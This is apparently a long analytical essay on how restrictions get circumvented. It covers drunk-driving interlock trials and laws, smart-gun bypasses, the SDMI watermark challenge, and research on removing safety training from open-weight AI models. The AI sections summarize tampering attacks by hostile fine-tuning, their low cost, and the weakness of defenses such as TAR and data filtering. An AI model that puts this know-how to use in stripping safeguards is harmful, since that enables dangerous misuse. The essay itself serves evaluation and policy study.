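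A comparison between two trials several years apart is weak evidence about supervision, because other things changed too. The Maryland researchers therefore ran a third trial, which randomly assigned 2,168 repeat offenders in the interlock program to close or standard monitoring of their interlock logs. Staff at Westat, the research company behind the trial, did the close monitoring, and the Motor Vehicle Administration did the standard monitoring. The researchers used the logs to count failed breath tests at startup, failed and refused retests, disconnections, and starts that broke the rules. They calculated each as a rate per 1,000 engine starts, since someone who drives more often has more opportunities to fail.

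The closely monitored drivers had lower rates of noncompliance on every measure. The difference was statistically significant for failed startup tests and for two summary measures that combined several kinds of noncompliance. Disconnections, the measure closest to a bypass, were also less common, but that difference was not statistically significant. Drivers in both groups complied better the longer they had the interlock.

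This is the best evidence that supervision changes behavior when the device stays the same, but it doesn't show that supervision prevents drunk driving. The car won't start when a driver fails the startup test, so fewer failures mean fewer attempts to drive that car after drinking. Voas points out that drivers can adapt to an interlock by drinking less, driving less, or planning their week so that they do the two at different times. A driver who took a friend's car on drinking nights would also have fewer failures on record.

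In the second trial, however, drivers faced almost no penalties for violations, yet they had fewer violations than a comparison group that reported to probation monitors. This suggests that the interlock and the license restriction have some effect even with hardly any supervision. Supervision adds to that effect, but how much is uncertain, because only the third trial randomized supervision, and it measured compliance instead of arrests.

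Maryland has since automated much of the monitoring. According to CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department registry of evaluated programs, a violation in any 30-day monitoring period adds a month to the driver's time on the interlock, and four such periods can bring back the original suspension. Drivers must also start the car at least 50 times a month or explain in writing why they didn't, which makes it harder to leave the interlocked car parked and use another. Since a 2019 change in the law, the state has required devices with cameras, according to the Maryland MVA's *Ignition Interlock Program*. The trials therefore tested an older program that was easier to evade than today's.

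### Studies without random assignment

Most interlock studies compare drivers who have the device with drivers who don't, without randomly assigning them. *Alcohol ignition interlock programmes for reducing drink driving recidivism* (Willis, Lybrand and Bellamy, 2004), a Cochrane systematic review, covered the early studies. According to Rauch and colleagues, interlock drivers reoffended less in all 14 of its controlled trials, and the difference was statistically significant in ten. But only the first Maryland trial was randomized, and the reviewers thought that poor methods and low participation ruled out firm conclusions.

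*Effectiveness of Ignition Interlocks for Preventing Alcohol-Impaired Driving and Alcohol-Related Crashes* (Elder, Voas and colleagues, 2011) reached a more confident conclusion. The review, done for a US public health task force, added four newer studies to the Cochrane evidence, for a total of 15. While interlocks were installed, re-arrests were a median of 67 percent lower than among drivers with suspended licenses, Automotive Fleet reported when the review came out.

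Selection bias could explain some of the reduction in re-arrests. In the typical program, only 13 percent of offenders took part, and they may have been the ones least likely to reoffend. They tended to be older and to have higher incomes. But they also tended to drive more and to have more or worse offenses, which would make the interlock look less effective than it is. Elder and colleagues believe the bias is small for two reasons. The first Maryland trial, which avoided this problem by assigning offenders at random, found about the same reduction as the other studies. And when drivers gave up their interlocks, their re-arrest rate rose sharply, which differences between volunteers and refusers can't explain.

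The first reason is now weaker. Even at the time, the match was less close than it looked, because the Maryland figure included many drivers without a device, while most of the other studies counted only people who had one. The second trial found a reduction of 36 percent, and even the 45 percent estimate for its drivers with devices is well below 67 percent. The rise after removal is better evidence, since it comes from comparing the same people at two times. It still doesn't show the effect of the device alone, because the license restriction and the monitoring usually end when the interlock is removed.

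California's experience suggests that selection bias can be large. From 2010, the state required an interlock after any drunk-driving conviction in four counties. In *Preventing Driving Under the Influence (DUI)*, Hedin, Raphael and Shem Tov (2026) describe a 2016 evaluation of the program by the state's Department of Motor Vehicles. Drivers who obeyed the order reoffended much less than others. But when the department compared everyone under an order with similar drivers elsewhere, it found no reduction in repeat convictions. Interlocks may have reduced reoffending among drivers who complied, but too many didn't comply for the effect to show in the whole group. It is also possible that interlocks had no effect and that careful drivers were more likely to comply.

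Hedin and colleagues then estimated the effect without relying on volunteers. In 2019, a California law began requiring interlocks for repeat offenders and for drunk drivers who had injured someone, just as the four-county program expired. The rules therefore became stricter in 54 counties and looser in the other four, and the share of arrested drivers who installed an interlock within two years rose by about 25 percentage points in the 54 counties relative to the four. The economists compared the change in reoffending between the two groups, attributed the difference to interlocks, and scaled it up to estimate the effect of installing one. By this estimate, an interlock reduces the chance of a new drunk-driving arrest within two years by 17 percent, of an alcohol-related crash by 25 percent, and of such a crash with injuries by 17 percent.

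These reductions are much smaller than the 67 percent in the review, partly because the two years start at the arrest and so include months before the driver got the interlock and, for some, months after it was removed. The estimate also reflects people who installed an interlock because the law required it, and they may respond less than volunteers do. It is based on the assumption that reoffending would otherwise have changed equally in both groups of counties. The pandemic could have made that assumption wrong, since it disrupted courts and driving soon after the law took effect, and Los Angeles is one of the four counties.

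In their earlier report for the state, *An Evaluation of an Expansion of the Use of Ignition Interlock Devices* (2024), the economists found that interlocks reduced new arrests most among first-time offenders but reduced crashes most among people with earlier convictions. The Maryland trials included only repeat offenders, so their results may not apply to the first-time offenders whom many states now cover.

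No newer trial has replaced the two Maryland trials as the main evidence on interlocks. Hedin and colleagues still regard the first as the strongest evidence that interlocks reduce reoffending while they are in use. A meta-analysis by the Washington State Institute for Public Policy (WSIPP) combines only four results, two of them from Maryland. CrimeSolutions rates Maryland's program "Effective" based on the same two trials. Several official endorsements therefore rely on trials in one state, where the participants were repeat offenders, mostly white men, who had asked for their licenses back.

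### More crashes overall

Drivers with interlocks are arrested less often for drunk driving, but some studies found that they crash more. Elder and colleagues report that in Quebec, first-time offenders with an interlock had 3.6 times as many crashes of all kinds as those with suspended licenses, and repeat offenders had 2.2 times as many. In California, drivers with interlocks had an 84 percent higher risk of a crash than the comparison group.

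The most likely reason drivers with interlocks crashed more than suspended drivers is that they drove more. An interlock usually comes with permission to drive, which the suspended drivers lacked. Many suspended drivers keep driving illegally, but they make fewer and shorter trips. The Quebec study also separately examined nighttime crashes involving a single vehicle, which often involve alcohol. For first-time offenders, these were about as common with an interlock as with a suspension. For repeat offenders, they were 54 percent less common with an interlock, although the numbers were too small to rule out chance. If interlocks had made people drive more recklessly, these crashes should have increased too. Californians with interlocks also crashed about as often as ordinary drivers in the state, so their crash rate was high only compared with that of suspended drivers.

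The explanation may be incomplete, because it would require the first-time offenders in Quebec to have driven more than three times as far as the suspended drivers, assuming the same risk per mile. An interlock also does not prevent speeding or inattention. Hedin and colleagues report that California's Department of Motor Vehicles, in its 2016 evaluation, suggested that people with drunk-driving convictions are riskier drivers even when sober.

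An earlier California evaluation by DeYoung, Tashima and Masten (2004) supports the same conclusion. It covered people caught driving while their licenses were suspended for drunk driving. Those whom judges ordered to install an interlock had 24 percent fewer crashes over three years than those without an order, but no fewer drunk-driving offenses. Those who installed one had fewer drunk-driving offenses but more crashes. Perhaps many drivers responded to the order by driving less, and only those who got the device returned to normal driving.

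Whether an interlock makes the roads safer depends on the alternative. It should reduce crashes compared with letting the same person drive freely. It allows more crashes than a suspension that the driver obeys, but it lets the person get to work. Many drivers ignore their suspensions, and the effect of an interlock compared with an ignored suspension lies somewhere between these two cases.

### After the interlock comes out

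If an interlock works only by blocking drunk trips, its benefit should end when a technician removes it. The first Maryland trial fits that prediction. In the second year, after the restriction had ended, 3.5 percent of the remaining interlock drivers and 2.6 percent of the remaining comparison drivers committed a violation. The difference was not statistically significant.

But this comparison left out everyone who had offended in the first year, which removed 46 people from the comparison group and only 17 from the interlock group. The two groups were no longer alike, because the comparison group had lost more of its most dangerous drivers. Some interlock drivers may also have committed in the second year the offense that the device had prevented in the first. Over both years, still fewer interlock drivers than comparison drivers had at least one violation (41 versus 63).

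In the second trial, by contrast, the interlock group's risk was still 26 percent lower in the two years after the program. Rauch and colleagues suggest that two years with an interlock had retrained the drivers, and that one year had been too short. Their figures for this period include everyone who was randomly assigned, so they avoid the first trial's problem. But the result is only just statistically significant, and before adjustment for the drivers' characteristics, the margin of error reaches no effect.

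The two trials reached different conclusions, but their results after the interlocks were removed differ by no more than chance could produce. Pooling them gives about 18 percent fewer violations among drivers who had used interlocks, with a plausible range from 36 percent fewer to 5 percent more, so interlocks may have a modest lasting benefit or none.

The studies without randomization suggest that interlocks have little or no lasting effect after removal. In the Cochrane review's nine studies comparing drivers with and without a device, the median re-arrest rate after removal was 7 percent lower in the interlock group, but some studies found higher rates and others lower. Repeat offenders in the programs that Elder and colleagues reviewed typically had the interlock for 18 months, and some drivers had it for three years, so a longer period doesn't obviously produce a lasting change.

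In New Mexico, Roth et al. (2007) found that interlocks reduced reoffending by 65 percent while installed and made no significant difference in the three years after removal. Over the full four years, the interlock drivers still had fewer offenses in total, because they didn't offend more after removal to offset the earlier reduction.

Newswise's *Ignition interlock devices help reduce DUI in short term* describes interviews with 153 people in upstate New York with drunk-driving convictions, most of them heavy drinkers, around the time they got an interlock, while they had it and after it was removed. According to Hedin and colleagues' summary of the findings, drinking and driving after drinking both fell after the arrest and stayed lower throughout the interlock period. Both rose again after removal, but not to their old level. The fall began before the interlock was installed, so the arrest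 may explain much of it, but the study had no comparison group to test this.

One way programs have tried to make the benefit last is to keep the interlock in the car until the driver has gone some months without a failed test. GHSA (2023), the association of state highway safety offices, found that 1.7 percent of drivers in Tennessee and 3.7 percent in Washington reoffended after installation under such rules, compared with 5.6 percent in Arkansas, which lacked them. However, the states' records were poor, and the states differ in many other ways.

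The other is to treat the drinking. Florida began requiring alcohol treatment for drivers whose interlock had repeatedly locked them out. *Mandating Treatment Based on Interlock Performance* compared 640 treated repeat offenders with 806 similar drivers who had an interlock but no such requirement. After the interlock was removed, the treated drivers reoffended 32 percent less, with a margin of error from 9 to 49 percent. The researchers matched the two groups instead of randomizing them, so they may have missed differences in motivation. Florida's program used the interlock's log to identify drivers who needed treatment while the device was still there to keep them from driving drunk.

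## Tests in which experts try to defeat the restriction

The interlock trials followed ordinary drivers and counted their offenses. Much of the evidence on smart guns, copy protection and AI safeguards comes instead from studies in which skilled people try to defeat the restriction and report what they needed to do so.

Experts who succeed prove that a bypass exists and set an upper limit on the money and effort it takes, since somebody else may find an easier one. A failure shows only that these testers could not find a bypass with the time and equipment they had. An expert test therefore estimates *c* in the earlier formula, the money and effort a bypass takes, but not how many owners want the restriction gone badly enough to go to that trouble. The number of such owners matters more for guns, where a bypass must usually be repeated on each one, than for games and downloadable AI models.

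### Smart guns

Greene's 2013 review for the National Institute of Justice included no physical testing, and earlier prototypes were hardly fit for it. The institute gave the gunmaker Colt about $500,000 in 1997, but the two prototypes Colt showed in 2000 were too unreliable and fragile for serious test firing. Smith & Wesson received $3.7 million and proposed to deliver 50 guns for testing, but delivered only two. Two smaller companies reported better results. iGun tested its own shotgun and found it reliable, and Kodiak Industries expected its fingerprint lock to fail once in 10,000 uses. These were the companies' own assessments of reliability, not tests of whether a thief could defeat the locks.

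The institute held a Gun Safety Technology Challenge in 2015. The Maryland Handgun Roster Board listed the challenge in its 2025 report, but still called Greene's review the most recent significant one and knew of no public evaluation since.

In the best-known attack on a smart gun, a security researcher using the name Plore showed that a person holding the Armatix iP1 could fire it without the watch that unlocks it. Plore demonstrated the attack in July 2017 at the DEF CON hacker conference in Las Vegas, using parts that cost about $15. Plore could also keep the gun from firing for its rightful owner. Repeating the attack takes much less skill than the expert needed to find these weaknesses. The bypass has to be done on each gun separately, but at $15 that is a small obstacle for a thief who has heard of it.

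No independent test results are public for Biofire's pistol. The Maryland board asked the company for third-party tests, including attempts to break into the gun's software and hardware. Biofire either could not provide any or would not say publicly that it had commissioned them. The board regards such testing as best practice for electronic guns, but its rules cover whether a handgun is acceptable for public use, not how well a lock works. It had therefore approved the pistol for sale in December 2024. The lock may be strong, but buyers have only the company's word for that.

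Board members also worried that someone might alter the electronic trigger to make the pistol fire automatically, then share the method online. Owners of paintball guns already buy replacement circuit boards to make their guns fire automatically. If the same happened with smart guns, lawful owners would have a reason to tamper with electronics that they otherwise want to keep working.

### The music industry's challenge

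In September 2000 the Secure Digital Music Initiative (SDMI), a group of record and technology companies, invited the public to attack several protections it was considering. It offered up to $10,000 and gave contestants about three weeks. Four of the protections were watermarks, faint signals hidden in a recording that players would detect and use to block unauthorized copies. They received sample recordings and could submit altered ones online to learn whether their attacks had worked, but SDMI didn't tell contestants how the watermarks worked.

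A team led by Edward Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton University, reported that it had defeated all four watermarks. Pirates would have had an easier task, because they could have taken players apart and worked without a deadline.

Felten's team gave up the prize money because accepting it would have required them to keep their findings secret. In April 2001, shortly before the researchers were due to present their paper at a conference, a lawyer for the Recording Industry Association of America warned them against publishing it. He said publication could expose them to action under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, the 1998 law against circumventing copy protection. They withdrew the paper and later went to court for the right to publish. The industry said it had never intended to sue, and the team presented its results that August.

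If researchers risk a lawsuit by announcing that they have broken a protection, the lack of such announcements is weaker evidence that the protection works.

### How researchers measure tamper resistance

Open-weight AI models are much easier to study than guns because a researcher can download one and attack as many copies as the budget allows. In the basic test, researchers send the model harmful requests and score the answers, tamper with the model, and then send the requests again. They also check whether the model has kept its general abilities.

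In TAMPERBENCH, an automated grader scores each answer's harmfulness from 0 to 1, based on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer was. The model also answers 560 questions from MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. Hossain and colleagues counted a tampered model only if its exam score had fallen by no more than a tenth. When they dropped this limit and looked only for the most harmful answers, the exam score of one model, Qwen3-8B, fell from 59 to 18 percent.

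They also tried 40 settings for each combination of model and attack and reported the worst result for the defense, because a defense can look strong when the tester attacks it clumsily. Researchers often report that such defenses withstand thousands or tens of thousands of steps of hostile retraining, where a step is one small adjustment of the weights. According to a review that Hossain and colleagues cite, outside testers have confirmed resistance to several hundred steps at most.

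The benchmark covers nine kinds of tampering. Six retrain the model on harmful examples. Two retrain it on harmless material, as a business might when adapting a model to its own needs, and one interferes with the model's internal states while it runs. Each of the 21 models failed against at least one method, and every model's worst score was above 0.74, where higher is worse. Undefended models with seven or eight billion parameters averaged 0.82 to 0.85 across the malicious methods. In a smaller trial, models with 32 and 70 billion parameters scored 0.86 and 0.93, slightly worse than the smaller models.

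The grader judges how an answer reads, and nobody carries out the instructions, so a score of 0.85 does not mean that they would work 85 percent of the time. Mistral-7B-Instruct scored 0.64 before any tampering, so its 0.90 afterwards reflects safeguards that were already weak more than safeguards that were easy to remove. Among the Llama models, the versions trained to follow instructions refused about as often as the raw versions but ended up with higher scores, apparently because they wrote better answers.

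### Training a model to keep refusing

The first tamper-resistant training methods tried to make refusals survive retraining. TAR, from 2024, simulates attacks during training and adjusts the weights so that the model still refuses after each one. SEAM, from 2025, ties harmful and useful abilities together, so that retraining the model for harm also damages its useful abilities.

Hossain and colleagues attacked five defended models that other researchers had published. They also rebuilt seven defenses and applied each to three models. The table gives results for one of these, Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The general ability figures for TAR and CRL come from the published versions.

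| Defense | Average harmfulness after malicious tampering | Exam score before tampering |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.85 | About 45% |
| TAR | 0.79 | 18% |
| CRL | Within 0.04 of no defense | About 45% |
| Booster | Within 0.04 of no defense | 14 points lower than with no defense |
| RSN-Tune, SDD | Within 0.04 of no defense | Not singled out for large losses |
| CTRL, T-Vaccine | 0.70 or higher | 7 to 9% |

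No defense clearly wins. CTRL and T-Vaccine left the model doing no better on the exam than guessing, since most questions offer ten answers, and it still produced harmful text after tampering. TAR helped a little on this model and not at all on the other two. In its published version it lowered the worst score from 0.88 to 0.76, but some of that may reflect a less capable model instead of a more stubborn one. (Part of TAR's poor exam result came from answers in the wrong format. After regrading, the score was still only 24 percent.)

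*Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) found that simple, well-known techniques raised the success rate of harmful requests against the defenses TAR and SEAM from mostly below 10 percent to between 16 and 96 percent.

Like ordinary refusal training, all these methods leave the knowledge in the weights, where an attacker can look for another way to reach it.

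### Leaving the knowledge out

A developer can instead keep the model from learning dangerous material. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), a collaboration between the nonprofit research group EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, is the main demonstration. The team trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). The strictest filter dropped every document containing at least two terms from a list drawn from biology papers with possible weapons uses, which removed 8 to 9 percent of the documents. A less strict version passed some of the flagged documents to a small classifier for a second check. Filtering used less than 1 percent of the computing needed for training.

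The team measured success with questions on fairly harmless biology related to weapons. The filtered models did much worse on these than the unfiltered one, and about as well on unrelated subjects. The researchers then retrained them on 305 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed. The filtered models withstood this retraining for up to 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as models with the best earlier defenses. Retraining on ordinary encyclopedia text did not restore any of the missing knowledge, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a defense that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful material.

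A filtered model could still use a passage containing the answer when the researchers supplied one. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defenses stopped an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied passages. Filtering seems to work for facts but not for attitudes. In further tests on another group's models, removing toxic text from the training data did not consistently make a model harder to retrain into harmful behavior. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise scientific facts come from a few documents, while a model can learn rudeness or compliance almost anywhere.

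The researchers also tried teaching the model false biology. This added little or nothing to the effect of filtering and often raised the model's test score, perhaps because even wrong biology made the subject more familiar.

### What it costs to put the knowledge back

The attack's ten thousand steps took about 17 hours on two high-end chips. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that a single run would cost about $50. O'Brien and colleagues concede that someone who can retrain a model for 100 steps can almost certainly continue for a few thousand more.

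They expect data to be the bigger obstacle. The biology test and its companion datasets, which also cover other hazards, cost over $200,000 to create. Assembling truly dangerous data might take rare expertise and tens of thousands of dollars. That estimate is rough because nobody has measured how good the data must be, and an attacker may not need a carefully curated collection.

Maiwald and colleagues, several of them from the UK AI Security Institute, tested filtering where suitable data are easier to find. Protein language models learn from the sequences of building blocks in proteins, much as chatbots learn from text. Biologists use them to predict how a mutation will affect a protein. Some developers leave virus proteins out of the training data in case the model could help design a dangerous virus. The researchers trained models of 8 million to 3 billion parameters on data with and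 without virus proteins.

Filtering worked better on the larger models. As the models grew, the unfiltered ones became much better at predicting mutations in viruses, while the filtered ones achieved only 36 percent of that gain. Filtering barely reduced performance on other proteins. But retraining on the missing proteins restored the lost performance at every size. For the largest model, this took 12 to 20 hours on one chip and cost $47 to $79. That is less than half a percent of the computing used to train the original model, by the usual rule of thumb. The retrained models became slightly worse at non-virus proteins, but this loss was far smaller than their gain on virus proteins.

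A newer method suppresses the unwanted knowledge throughout training. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, removed medical documents from the training data, using medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they added one step that made the model worse at predicting some of the removed documents. They then measured how much medical text an attacker needed to make the model predict as well as an unfiltered one. At about 1 billion parameters, the attacker needed 20 times as much text as for a model with filtering alone. The advantage was threefold at 113 million parameters and grew with each larger size. General knowledge suffered little, though biology, which is close to medicine, suffered more.

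The attacker needed 2.09 million tokens instead of 0.10 million, about 20 times as many, but that can still be cheap in absolute terms. The last two rows of the table convert these token counts into computation, using the usual rule of thumb, and into money, using the price from Maiwald and colleagues.

| What the developers kept out | Model size | Approximate computing cost to restore it |
|---|---|---|
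| Biology text related to weapons (O'Brien and colleagues) | 6.9 billion parameters | $50 |
| Virus proteins (Maiwald and colleagues) | 3 billion | $47 to $79 |
| Medical text, by filtering (Glarou and Jaggi) | 1 billion | 0.2 cents |
| Medical text, by filtering and suppression (Glarou and Jaggi) | 1 billion | 4 cents |

The rows are not directly comparable, because each team defined recovery differently. Matching an unfiltered model at predicting the next word of a medical paper is probably easier than matching it on an exam. On medical questions, the suppressed model still did worse than the merely filtered one after a longer attack. The costs also leave out the data, failed attempts and the attacker's time. Even so, the cost of computing alone is unlikely to stop anyone who has the data and the time.

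### Does filtering really slow an attacker down?

In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) question whether the filtered models of O'Brien and colleagues were slow to retrain because they lacked knowledge. How fast a model learns depends partly on how its weights are arranged, so two models that give identical answers can learn at very different speeds.

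Even if a model's output contains no information about the right answer, a single training step may be enough to correct it. Suppose the input *x* is always 1 or −1, the right answer is *x* itself, and the model outputs *ax*, where *a* is its only parameter. At *a* = 0 the output is always 0, so it contains no information about the answer. Training reduces the error ½(*a* − 1)², whose slope at *a* = 0 is −1. One training step of size 1 therefore moves *a* to 1, and the model is then right every time.

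Rosati and colleagues then tested the actual models. After an alteration that took little compute and left its answers unchanged, the filtered model learned the questions in a short retraining run about as well as the unfiltered one, with 69.3 against 68.9 percent correct. Without the alteration, it had reached 58.5 percent. They also made the unfiltered model slower to retrain than the filtered one, without removing any knowledge from it. They conclude that filtering may provide little or no tamper resistance.

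Their own figures support a milder conclusion. On questions the models had not seen during retraining, which test knowledge better, the altered filtered model scored 54 percent and the unfiltered one 60 percent. The gap had been about 15 points before the alteration, so it shrank by more than half but may not have disappeared. With only three runs per model, the 6-point difference could also be due to chance. The attack lasted 293 steps and used exam questions, whereas O'Brien and colleagues had used thousands of steps and scientific text in the original one.

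The criticism still affects how all such comparisons should be read. If an attacker can rearrange a model with little effort before retraining it, a defense should be judged by how well it resists retraining in the arrangement that suits the attacker best. The twentyfold advantage that Glarou and Jaggi found might shrink if the attacker rearranged the model first.

### Developers' tests before release

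A developer that expects its safeguards to fail can test how dangerous the model would be without them. OpenAI did this before it released gpt-oss, its open-weight model, in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company's own researchers played an attacker who had strong technical skills, relevant data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but could not build a comparable model from scratch.

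After further training, the model refused almost no unsafe requests and kept its general abilities. The researchers then attempted the harder task of making it as capable as possible in biology and in hacking.

The model improved considerably in biology. The released version scored 0 on one set of questions about creating biological threats because it always refused, but the retrained version scored above the experts' level. It remained below the experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, even after training aimed at that weakness. It did worse than o3, a hosted OpenAI model of the time, on all but one of OpenAI's own biology tests. The two models scored about the same in tests run with SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks.

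The extra training made little difference on hacking tasks, because the original model never refused them and failed mostly through poor planning and clumsy use of tools. In simulated computer networks, neither version completed any task without hints.

OpenAI rates a model as "High" risk in biology if it could meaningfully help a novice who is trying to create a known biological threat. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisers concluded that even the retrained model did not reach the "High" level in biology or hacking.

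This is much stronger evidence than a count of how often the released model refuses. Few attackers could match OpenAI's training methods, so the test was stricter than most real attacks. It may have been too mild in other ways, because the data were limited, the tools were simple, and the researchers did not put back the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out. OpenAI also had an interest in the result, because it wanted to release the model. Finally, the test was done at one point in time, but attackers can keep the downloaded model and try again as their data and tools improve.

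The comparison with rival open-weight models is also flawed. OpenAI found that another open-weight model already did about as well as gpt-oss on most biology tests, so releasing gpt-oss would add little danger. But the researchers retrained only their own model, which makes gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to its rivals than it was and leaves the rivals' worst-case danger unknown. Wallace and colleagues add that a series of releases, each only slightly more capable than the last, could eventually reach a dangerous level without any single release standing out.

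Filtering out only part of the material on a subject apparently isn't enough if the model can still learn the subject from what remains. OpenAI trained gpt-oss on only about half as much of several biology datasets as usual, yet in the same test it did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a model of similar general ability that had the full amount. The "strong" filter of O'Brien and colleagues, by contrast, tried to remove nearly everything on the subject.

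Other developers have published few tests of this kind. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) found only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported hostile retraining tests done before release.

### Casual users and skilled attackers

Most of these tests assume a competent attacker, but many people who want a forbidden answer will just type the question. Ordinary refusal training stops most of them. In experiments by Kuo and colleagues, a standard Llama model with no special defense gave harmful answers to between 5 and 13 percent of requests that used no trick.

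Some users weaken the safeguards without meaning to. When Hossain and colleagues retrained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on harmless data, its harmfulness score averaged 0.35, and CRL reduced this to 0.26. A defense like CRL, which did almost nothing against deliberate attacks, may still help a company that only wants to customize its model. Filtering is even better here, because harmless retraining can't easily restore facts the model never learned.

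Hossain and colleagues also tried a weak deliberate attack, with at most 64 steps of retraining and only 2 percent harmful examples. After they adjusted the defenses to resist this attack, one defense, Booster, cut the harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on Llama-3-8B. A real attacker who fails with 64 steps can run more. Against the full-strength attack, the adjusted defenses all still allowed scores of at least 0.82.

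The number of retraining steps a defense withstands is therefore a poor guide to how many people it stops. Someone who has never retrained a model may give up at the start, whether the defense lasts 100 steps or 10,000, while someone who knows how to do it will hardly notice the extra steps. Filtering probably does the most to stop people between these two groups, who could run the retraining but lack the right data. None of the tests measured how large that middle group is.

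But even a casual user can download a model that a skilled attacker has already altered to remove its refusals or restore filtered knowledge.

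## Effects on crash deaths, game and music sales, and gun deaths

Whether an expert can defeat a restriction is a separate question from how many lives or sales it saves in ordinary use. To estimate its effect, researchers have mostly relied on changes that nobody randomized. States passed interlock laws in different years, crackers defeated some games much sooner than others, and one record company dropped copy protection two years before its rivals. These differences let researchers compare places or products that have a restriction with similar ones that don't, but the comparison is misleading if something else changed at the same time.

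### State interlock laws

Every American state allows or requires interlocks for some drunk drivers. Some states leave the decision to a judge. Others require interlocks for repeat offenders, and some of these also require them for first offenders whose blood alcohol was 0.15 percent or more, nearly twice the legal limit. The strictest laws cover everyone convicted of drunk driving. Outside California, the number of states with such laws rose from 3 in 2001 to 29 in 2019.

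*Ignition Interlock Laws* (McGinty et al., 2017) used records of fatal crashes from 1982 to 2013 to compare rates before and after each state's law, adjusting for other traffic-safety laws and for trends over time. Laws requiring interlocks for all drunk-driving offenders were associated with 7 percent fewer fatal crashes involving a driver over the 0.08 limit. That amounts to about 1,250 fatal crashes prevented since 1993, according to Medical Xpress' *Ignition interlock laws reduce alcohol-involved fatal crashes* (2017).

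The 7 percent estimate may be too low. McGinty and colleagues adjusted for the national rate of drunk-driving crashes to separate the laws' effect from the general decline in drunk driving. If interlock laws work, they also lower the national rate, so the adjustment removes part of their effect.

*Impact of State Ignition Interlock Laws on Alcohol-Involved Crash Deaths* (Kaufman and Wiebe, 2016) compared 18 states that adopted laws requiring interlocks for all drunk-driving offenders from 2004 to 2013 with the other 32. CrimeSolutions reports that, after adjustment, the 18 states had 4.7 alcohol-related crash deaths per 100,000 people a year, compared with 5.5 in the others. The rate was 15 percent lower in the states with these laws, but a 2025 review, *Motor Vehicle Safety*, gives a margin of error of about 2 to 27 percent.

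To get a better comparison within each state, Teoh, Fell and colleagues (2021), in *State alcohol ignition interlock laws and fatal crashes*, counted the drunk drivers in fatal crashes and the drivers in fatal crashes where nobody was impaired, for every quarter from 2001 to 2019. Safer cars or a recession should reduce both numbers, but an interlock law should reduce only the first. They also adjusted for unemployment, which might affect how recklessly people behave, and left out California because its rules varied by county.

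The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which funded this study, announced a first version of the results in 2018. The published estimates are much larger:

| Whom the law covers | Fewer drunk drivers in fatal crashes than with no law: first version | Published version |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat offenders only | 3%, not statistically significant | 9% |
| Repeat offenders and first offenders at 0.15 or more | 8% | 20% |
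| All offenders | 16% | 26% |

According to a note added to IIHS's *State laws mandating interlocks for all DUI offenders save lives* (2018), the researchers substantially revised the paper during peer review and added more years of data. The note doesn't separate the effects of the two changes. The institute also raised its estimate of the deaths that all-offender laws in every state would have prevented in 2016, from 543 to 714. When reasonable changes to an analysis move the result by 10 percentage points, its true uncertainty is larger than the published margin of error, even though peer review may well have improved the method.

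The three studies disagree partly because they compare different things. Teoh and colleagues compared all-offender laws with no law. By their estimates, an all-offender law would have an advantage of about 19 percent over a law for repeat offenders only, and 7 or 8 percent over one that also covers high-alcohol first offenders. Kaufman and Wiebe compared all-offender states with states that had a mixture of weaker laws, so their estimate of 15 percent is compatible with Teoh and colleagues' larger one.

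The published counts still give reasons to doubt the estimates by Teoh and colleagues. The number of drunk drivers in fatal crashes for every 100 drivers in the sober comparison group fell 21 percent, from 35 in 2001 to 28 in 2019. If the estimates are right, the spread of interlock laws would by itself have produced a fall of about 15 percent, which is a lot to credit to one policy over two decades in which policing, other laws and the availability of rides home also changed. The researchers had no consistent way to measure differences in enforcement.

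From 2014 to 2019, the number of drunk drivers in fatal crashes hardly changed, while the comparison group of sober drivers grew by more than a sixth, so the ratio fell. Perhaps drunk crashes would have increased just as much without the laws. But if the increase in sober crashes came from something that mainly affects sober drivers, this method wrongly attributes the lower ratio to interlocks.

### Can the devices account for the fall in deaths?

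An interlock law can save lives directly, by putting devices in offenders' cars, or indirectly, by deterring people who don't want one. The direct effect is roughly:

direct effect = share of drunk drivers in fatal crashes who have an earlier offense × share of offenders who install a device × reduction in their offending

If 35 to 40 percent of fatally injured drinking drivers had an earlier offense, 20 percent of offenders install an interlock, and the device reduces their offending by 65 percent, then the direct effect is to prevent about 5 percent of drinking drivers' deaths. The table uses 37.5 percent, the middle of the range, and varies the other two assumptions one at a time.

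| Assumption | Direct effect on drunk drivers in fatal crashes |
|---|---|
| Starting case | 4.9% |
| 38 percent of offenders install a device | 9.3% |
| Every offender installs a device | 24% |
| The device reduces drunk-driving crashes by only 25 percent | 1.9% |
| Offenders have the device for only one of the ten years after their offense | 0.5% |

Without any deterrence, 29 percent of offenders would have to install an interlock to produce an effect of 7 percent, which is plausible. An effect of 15 percent would require 62 percent of offenders to install one. Even if every offender did, the effect would not reach 26 percent.

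The inputs are uncertain, and most of the likely errors inflate the estimated direct effect. The share with an earlier offense is an assumption. According to *Preventing Impaired Driving*, one study found that drivers killed in alcohol-related crashes were eight times as likely as other licensed drivers to have had a drunk-driving conviction in the previous five years. At that ratio, the share would be 35 to 40 percent only if 4 or 5 percent of all licensed drivers had such a conviction. Counting older offenses would raise the share, but most people with old offenses no longer have an interlock.

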